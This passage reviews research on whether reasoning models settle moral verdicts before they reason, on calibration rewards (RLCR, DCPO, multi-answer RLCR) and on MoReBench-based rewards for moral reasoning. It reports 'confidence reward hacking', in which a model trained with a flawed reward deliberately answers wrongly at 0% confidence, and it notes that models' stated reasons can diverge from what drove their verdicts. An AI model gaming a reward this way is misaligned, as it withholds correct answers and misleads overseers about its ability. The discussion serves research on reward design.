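Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, used probes to predict whether four open reasoning models would refuse a request. At the first token of reasoning, the probes had an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95. Turning thinking on did not change the usual outcome for 70% to 97% of prompts. Between 15% and 34% of the reasoning texts switched at least once between favouring refusal and favouring compliance, but 71% to 92% of those switches had no significant effect on the response.

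Many requests are plainly harmful or harmless, and the probe may only be detecting that, so successful prediction doesn't prove that the model has already decided. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, went further by altering the activations that seemed to represent a decision about whether to use a software tool. This reversed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. In the reasoning that followed, the model often justified the new decision instead of resisting it.

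This can be reconciled with the experiment by Yaldiz and colleagues, in which swapping the reasoning almost always reversed the decision. A model's initial leaning may determine which argument it writes, and the argument may then determine the final token.

Some decisions do form during reasoning. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) could predict answers early on easy recall questions, but found signs of genuine reasoning on difficult science questions. When a model backtracked, its internal prediction of the answer had usually shifted too. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that can choose not to act. For the first three-quarters of the reasoning, its probes had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68, little better than a text-only baseline. Their AUROC reached 0.976 at the end, although probes at that point may partly be detecting the explanation the model has just written.

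Models' written moral reasoning often appears undecided. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) found that models switched ethical framework in more than 55% of consecutive reasoning steps. But Yuan and colleagues looked at cases where reasoning had changed a model's choice, forced an answer after each sentence, and found that the answer settled long before the reasoning ended. In some cases, the instruction to reason changed the answer before the model had written any reasoning.

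A model's stated reasons can also differ from those that led to its verdict. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) tested models on more than 600 trolley problems. When reasoning before the verdict, the models tended to appeal to duties, but when explaining it afterwards, they put more weight on consequences. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), the type of moral principle that models cited did not determine which action they chose. The frameworks that Madur's models named may therefore be a poor guide to how they reached their verdicts.

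If a model usually settles on a moral verdict before it reasons, it could set out both sides of the euthanasia debate and still give the answer it would have given at once. Thinking would then rarely change a verdict, which is what Madur found. But verdicts would also rarely change if the model reconsidered each question and confirmed its first answer. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could interrupt many fresh runs at several points and record how the verdicts split at each point. If the split stayed at 60 to 40 throughout, reasoning would have made the model neither more nor less decided, however certain each finished answer sounded.

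## Training models to state uncertainty, and what it needs from moral questions

An ordinary RLVR reward doesn't depend on a model's stated confidence, so a developer who wants honest probabilities has to reward them separately. Several methods do this, all by comparing the model's confidence with a label that marks its answer right or wrong, and they work well on questions with known answers. On a contested moral question, someone has to choose that label, and the choice largely determines what the model learns.

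### Rewarding honest confidence

In RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the method that Damani and colleagues propose, a model reasons, answers, analyses its uncertainty and then states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2,$$

which is correctness minus the squared gap between confidence and correctness. At 90% confidence, a correct answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 50% confidence, a correct answer earns 0.75 and a wrong one loses 0.25.

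Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being correct. Its average reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The last term disappears only when $q = p$, so the model does best by stating the true probability. Its expected reward is then $p^2$, which is higher for answers that are more likely to be correct, so training also favors choosing the best answer the model can find. The reward doesn't favor doubt, since understating the probability by 20 points lowers the expected reward by 0.04, the same as overstating it by 20 points.

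After training on HotpotQA, the RLCR model was about as accurate as its RLVR counterpart (62.1% against 63.0%), but its ECE was 0.03 instead of 0.37. On six unfamiliar datasets, its ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.40 for the base model. Its confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better there, with an AUROC of 0.68 against the base model's 0.54. A version trained on mathematics had an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on other tasks.

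Better calibration sometimes came with lower accuracy. One mathematics model was first trained to imitate 500 examples in which DeepSeek-R1 had analysed the uncertainty of a solution. It had the lowest ECE on unfamiliar tasks, 0.18, but its accuracy on them was 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%.

The RLCR models could also be confident in answers that contradict each other. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question and added up the model's average confidence in each distinct answer. If only one answer can be correct, the total should not exceed 100%. It stayed close to 100% on HotpotQA but often went above it on unfamiliar datasets, though by less than for the RLVR model. A model with this flaw might answer the same moral dilemma twice and give opposite verdicts, each with 80% confidence.

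### Where a confidence reward can go wrong

Ma and colleagues, whose models lost some accuracy under RLCR, developed DCPO (Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization), which rewards the reasoning and answer tokens only for correctness and the tokens that state confidence only for calibration. Averaged over five sets of mathematics problems, DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR, so its advantage was mostly in accuracy. When the researchers applied the two rewards jointly instead, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE doubled to 0.258.

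DCPO measures the absolute gap between confidence and its target instead of the squared gap. As *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* points out, this doesn't guarantee that honest reports earn the most. Suppose a model is right on 60% of some kind of question and can't tell which ones. If the target is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average gap is

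$$0.6(1-q) + 0.4q = 0.6 - 0.2q,$$

which is smallest at 100% confidence. Ma and colleagues soften the problem by mixing the response's own correctness with the share of its group that was correct. With an equal mix, the best report would still be 80%. Their trained models were nevertheless better calibrated than the alternatives, so the flaw may matter little in practice on mathematics.

A worse design can reward a model for deliberately giving wrong answers, which *On the effectiveness of reward functions* calls confidence reward hacking. If the reward is only $-(q-c)^2$, with nothing for correctness, a model can earn the maximum of 0 every time by giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. A small Qwen model learned to do this. Its accuracy on easy mathematics problems was 95.4% after training for correctness alone and 0.03% after training with this reward.

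Adding a reward for correctness doesn't always help. If the calibration term counts double, an honest report earns $p(2p-1)$ on average, which is negative whenever $p$ is below 50%. A model with a 30% chance of being right would lose 0.12 on average by trying, but could get 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. On a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, accuracy on easy questions was 53.0% with the doubled term and 62.7% with the correctness reward. On hard questions, it was 9.6% and 21.0%. Some of the models that hacked their rewards answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. RLCR avoids this incentive because an honest report earns $p^2$ on average, which is never negative.

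The same mistake could be serious on moral questions, where opinion may be split among many positions. If the labels come from people's opinions and no position has more than 30% support, a model trained with the doubled term would earn the most reward by stating a view that nobody holds.

### A dilemma that divides people 60 to 40

The theory behind these rewards assumes that each question has a well-defined set of correct answers. Consider again the widow with dementia, and suppose that 60 people in 100 would spare her the truth. The RLCR reward for answering "spare her" depends on where the label comes from:

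| Label | Average reward at 60% confidence | Average reward at 100% confidence | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The majority's view | 0.84 | 1.00 | 100% |
| One person's view, drawn at random | 0.36 | 0.20 | 60% |

If the label is the majority's view, "spare her" is always correct, and the reward trains the model to be certain of that answer even though 40% of people disagree. A single verdict from a panel of ethicists would have the same effect if the developers discarded the dissent.

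When each label is one person's view, the same formula rewards the model for stating 60%. The kidney study used labels of this kind for fine-tuning, but no calibration reward. Developers would also have to leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, because it can push predictions towards the extremes.

But the 60% measures how opinion divides, not how likely it is that sparing her is right. If the developers drew the labels from a country where 90% of people would spare her, the model would learn to state 90%, even though nobody had offered a new argument.

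Random labels also don't make the model's verdicts more varied. Answering "tell her" at 40% confidence earns a reward of only 0.16, so the model does best by always answering "spare her" and stating 60%. It would then give the same answer in every sample, even though its stated confidence reflected the division in the labels. Researchers who measured only agreement between samples would conclude that the training had made the model certain.

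### What trained confidence tracks

A developer could avoid choosing moral labels by training calibration on factual questions and hoping that it carries over to moral ones. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, notes that calibration training needs an external source of truth because a model can't compute for itself whether its answers are correct. But the model can pick up signs of how consistently it answers, and it may learn to rely on those.

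Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, tested what models learn from such training. They trained ten small open models to predict, before answering, how likely they were to get a multiple-choice question right. A probe on each model's activations supplied the prediction. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the models answered without written reasoning. Before training, the models' verbal estimates had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the probes' predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on held-out question categories.

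They then compared the predictions with the consistency of the model's answers. For a question with $M$ options and an answer entropy of $H$, consistency is

$$1 - \frac{H}{\log M},$$

which is 0 when the model spreads its answers evenly and 1 when it always gives the same one. The results for one model, Qwen3.5-9B, show the difference:

| Test questions | Correlation of confidence with accuracy | Correlation of confidence with consistency |
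|---|---|---|
| Medicine, specialties not in the training data | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic, very similar to the training data | 0.99 | 0.84 |

Confidence followed accuracy almost perfectly on arithmetic, but on medicine it followed consistency more closely and was far too high on many questions that the model reliably got wrong. When the researchers tested models trained on arithmetic on science and medicine, the models' confidence also switched to following consistency. Confidence tended to follow consistency more closely on questions further from the training data.

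Yax and colleagues suggest that models learn how well they usually do on familiar topics, much as an outside observer could. On other topics, they suggest, models rely on how concentrated their own answers are, a signal that is available for any question and that models learn earlier in training.

That signal is useful for facts, because a model that knows a subject tends to keep giving the same correct answer. Moral dilemmas are probably far from the factual training data, and a model can answer them consistently by following a crude rule. In the kidney study, DeepSeek-V3 chose the 18-year-old over the 32-year-old with two dependents in all 60 runs. If it had learned to treat consistency as a sign of accuracy, it would presumably state high confidence in that choice, even if the reasons for it were weak. With two options, a model that splits 60 to 40 has a consistency of 0.03, and one that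 splits 99 to 1 has a consistency of 0.92.

Calibration training could make the effects of RLVR more visible. If RLVR also narrows the range of answers a model gives to moral dilemmas, later calibration training on factual questions could teach the model to report that consistency as confidence.

This prediction comes from factual multiple-choice questions and models small enough to train on one graphics processor. Models trained with RLCR to reason about their uncertainty might learn a better signal than consistency. RLCR's improvement on unfamiliar datasets doesn't show whether they do, because basing confidence on consistency would also improve calibration on factual questions. Neither study tested moral dilemmas.

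Developers could also train a model to report its consistency openly, by predicting how often it would repeat its own verdict. They could check that prediction on any dilemma by sampling the model repeatedly, without needing an answer key. "I would say this nine times in ten" would then accurately describe the model, though users could easily mistake it for a 90% chance of being right.

### Rewarding moral reasoning

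A reward can also score the reasoning without scoring the verdict. *MoReBench* (2025) is a benchmark of 1,000 moral scenarios, such as whether to force yourself to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked as a kindness. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging responses, at least 20 for each scenario. A criterion might be whether the response identifies a particular consideration, explains a trade-off or gives harmful advice. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3, and a second expert reviewed each scenario's criteria. A language model judges which criteria a response meets.

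The criteria do not seem to favour one verdict. For 30 scenarios, some experts wrote a strong argument for one conclusion and others wrote one for the opposite conclusion. The two sets of arguments averaged scores of 0.53 and 0.55, a difference well within chance.

Models' MoReBench scores were only weakly correlated with their results on competition mathematics, programming, general knowledge and user preference, with correlations from −0.245 to 0.216. The researchers tested only 14 models, so they could have missed a moderate correlation. Smaller models often beat larger ones, possibly because they wrote longer reasoning that met more criteria. The result gives no reason to expect RLVR on mathematics to improve moral reasoning as a side effect, and it is not evidence about confidence.

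In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned the criteria into a reward. The reward is the share of positive points that a response earns minus the share of negative points that it triggers. A response that earns 30 of 40 positive points and triggers 1 of 5 negative points gets $0.75 - 0.20 = 0.55$. The researchers trained a small Qwen model to imitate GPT-5's judgments of the criteria, because using GPT-5 during training would have cost too much.

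They expected moral questions to suit a method that preserves diversity. Ordinary RLVR methods such as GRPO maximise the reward and can settle on one kind of response. FlowRL, the alternative they tested, trains a model to produce responses in proportion to an exponential function of their rewards, so two different responses with equal scores should remain equally common. The table shows average scores over eight samples, for ordinary dilemmas and for scenarios that ask the model to reason within a given moral theory:

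| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, dilemmas | Llama 3.1 8B, dilemmas | Qwen2.5-7B, theories | Llama 3.1 8B, theories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| PPO | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| GRPO | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| FlowRL | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

DAPO did best throughout, but FlowRL beat PPO and GRPO in every column. The ordinary methods differed more from each other than FlowRL did from DAPO, so preserving diversity neither clearly helped nor clearly hurt. The small judge also seems to have produced the final scores. It agreed with GPT-5 on 87% of judgments for the dilemmas but only 69% for the theories, and a method could have gained points by exploiting its mistakes.

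### Why high-scoring moral answers look alike

Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to how good answers are distributed. They took 500 high-scoring responses to each of several questions and plotted them by similarity of meaning. In the six cases they show, mathematical solutions formed several clusters, while moral responses concentrated in one.

They also compared six responses, two each from DAPO, REINFORCE++ and FlowRL, to a dilemma about a fashion blogger. A brand has sent her a dress and promised career opportunities in return for a positive review, but the dress is poor. All six listed similar considerations, compared the two options and recommended an honest but constructive review and a private message to the brand.

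Some of this agreement may come from the ethics of the case itself. Few people would defend misleading readers for personal gain, and the compromise lets the blogger respect most of what matters. But the case is a poor test of whether good moral answers converge in general, because some dilemmas, such as deciding which of two patients gets the only kidney, have no such attractive compromise.

The scoring rule also encourages similar answers. A response scores higher the more of the 20 or so criteria it covers, so the safest strategy is to list every stakeholder, give the pros and cons of each option and recommend something in between. FlowRL is meant to preserve variety, but its responses looked like the others, which suggests that the reward, or the models' tendencies before training, favoured that kind of answer. Two responses could also look similar on the plot because they discuss the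 same dress and brand, even if they reached opposite verdicts.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) provides further evidence that MoReBench's criteria accept a narrower range of answers than its dilemmas allow. Experts were instructed to write criteria that most good responses would meet and that didn't depend on one line of argument. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria in the public half of the benchmark, and it rewrote the 44% it judged too specific. With the new wording, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 out of 100.

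Some increase was inevitable because more general criteria are easier to meet, so it doesn't prove that the original wording was wrong. But if many criteria favour one line of argument, a model trained on them will learn to follow that line. Zhu and Lazar also had 11 models write their own criteria for 100 dilemmas. The models' lists contained 2.26 times as many unique considerations as the experts' lists. Of the models' considerations, 829 concerned uncertainty and the limits of one's own perspective, compared with 285 of the experts'. A reward based on the experts' criteria would miss many of these points.

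Neither paper tests whether broader criteria would lead to more varied answers. Researchers could train one model on the original criteria and another on the rewritten ones, then compare their verdicts on dilemmas without an obvious compromise. If both models still converged, there would be much less reason to blame the wording.

Zhang and colleagues didn't measure confidence. They report neither stated probabilities nor how often the models repeated a verdict before and after training, so the experiment can't show whether rewarding moral reasoning makes a model more certain.

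### Several answers, each with a probability

A model that gives only one answer has to leave the alternatives out or mention them in passing. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extended RLCR so that a model lists $K$ different answers with a probability for each. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared gap:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K} c_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i - c_i)^2.$$

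In one example, a patient is underweight, has a fever and is coughing up blood. The model gives a 40% probability of tuberculosis, 30% of pneumonia and 30% of bronchitis.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers at a time. On medical cases where several diagnoses could count as correct, its lists contained more correct diagnoses than three separate samples from a single-answer RLCR model (0.77 against 0.65 on their measure). Its first answer had an ECE of only 0.01 but was less accurate than the single-answer model's, at 43% compared with 55%. Asking the single-answer model for a list, without training it to produce one, worked much worse.

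On HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, the multi-answer model was worse calibrated than the single-answer RLCR model. The ECE of its first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the RLCR model. Even after training, its three probabilities tended to add up to 100%, although the correct answer was among its three answers less than 30% of the time.

The format suits the case of the widow well, because the model could list "spare her" at 60% and "tell her" at 40%. If each label is one person's view and the two options cover every view, exactly one listed answer always matches, so the reward depends only on the probabilities. Stating 60% and 40% earns 0.76 on average, while stating 100% and 0% earns 0.60. Unlike single-answer RLCR, this reward doesn't push the model towards one verdict, but it still teaches disagreement modelling.

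Labels could also record whether a panel considers an answer defensible. If the panel accepts both options, each should get a probability of 100%, for a total of 200%. A model whose probabilities must total 100% might instead give each option 50%, which would look like uncertainty about which one is acceptable. Puri and colleagues tested their method on diagnosis, factual questions and code, so how it would handle moral questions is unknown.

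### The objection from settled questions

More doubt isn't always an improvement, because some moral questions are settled. A model that was only 60% confident that a driver should wait for a pedestrian instead of running them over would be worse than one that was certain. False doubt could also do harm, for example if someone asked whether to report a colleague for hitting a child in their care and the model gave them a balanced survey of opinion.

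Parts of an open dilemma may be settled. The blogger shouldn't mislead her readers, but people could reasonably disagree about whether she should contact the brand before publishing. A single probability for the whole case would hide that difference.

Hedging can also be unhelpful without being false. MoReBench found that Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 often gave a detached analysis and recommended a "nuanced compromise" without concrete steps. Their reasoning met 32% and 39% of the criteria for a helpful outcome, compared with an average of 50% for all 14 models. These figures describe the reasoning before the final reply, so users may have received more practical advice.

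In principle, a calibration reward answers the objection, because it penalises too little confidence as well as too much. If the label for a settled question is always the same, a model that gives the right answer at 60% confidence gets a reward of 0.84 instead of 1. But this works only if the labels identify the settled questions correctly. If the labels are based on opinion, every consensus counts as settled, including mistaken ones, and a well-founded but unpopular view counts as doubtful.

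A good reply would therefore have to show that training lowers confidence selectively. Consider two invented models that start out equally confident:

| | Confidence on settled questions | Confidence on open questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models before training | 95% | 90% | 92.5% |
| Model A after training | 65% | 60% | 62.5% |
| Model B after training | 95% | 65% | 80% |

A study that reported only the average would show a larger drop in confidence for Model A, which has learned to hedge on everything, than for Model B, which has learned to tell the two kinds of question apart.

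People other than the model's developers would need to classify the questions, and they should give their reasons before training begins. Researchers could then check whether the result holds when they move disputed questions, such as the moral status of animals, from one category to the other.

The findings of Yax and colleagues suggest a harder test, which would include open dilemmas on which the model always gives the same verdict and settled questions on which its answers vary with rewording. If its confidence were high on the dilemmas and low on the settled questions, the model would have learned to report its own consistency. The reverse pattern, on kinds of question absent from training, would be good evidence that it had learned something about which moral questions are open.
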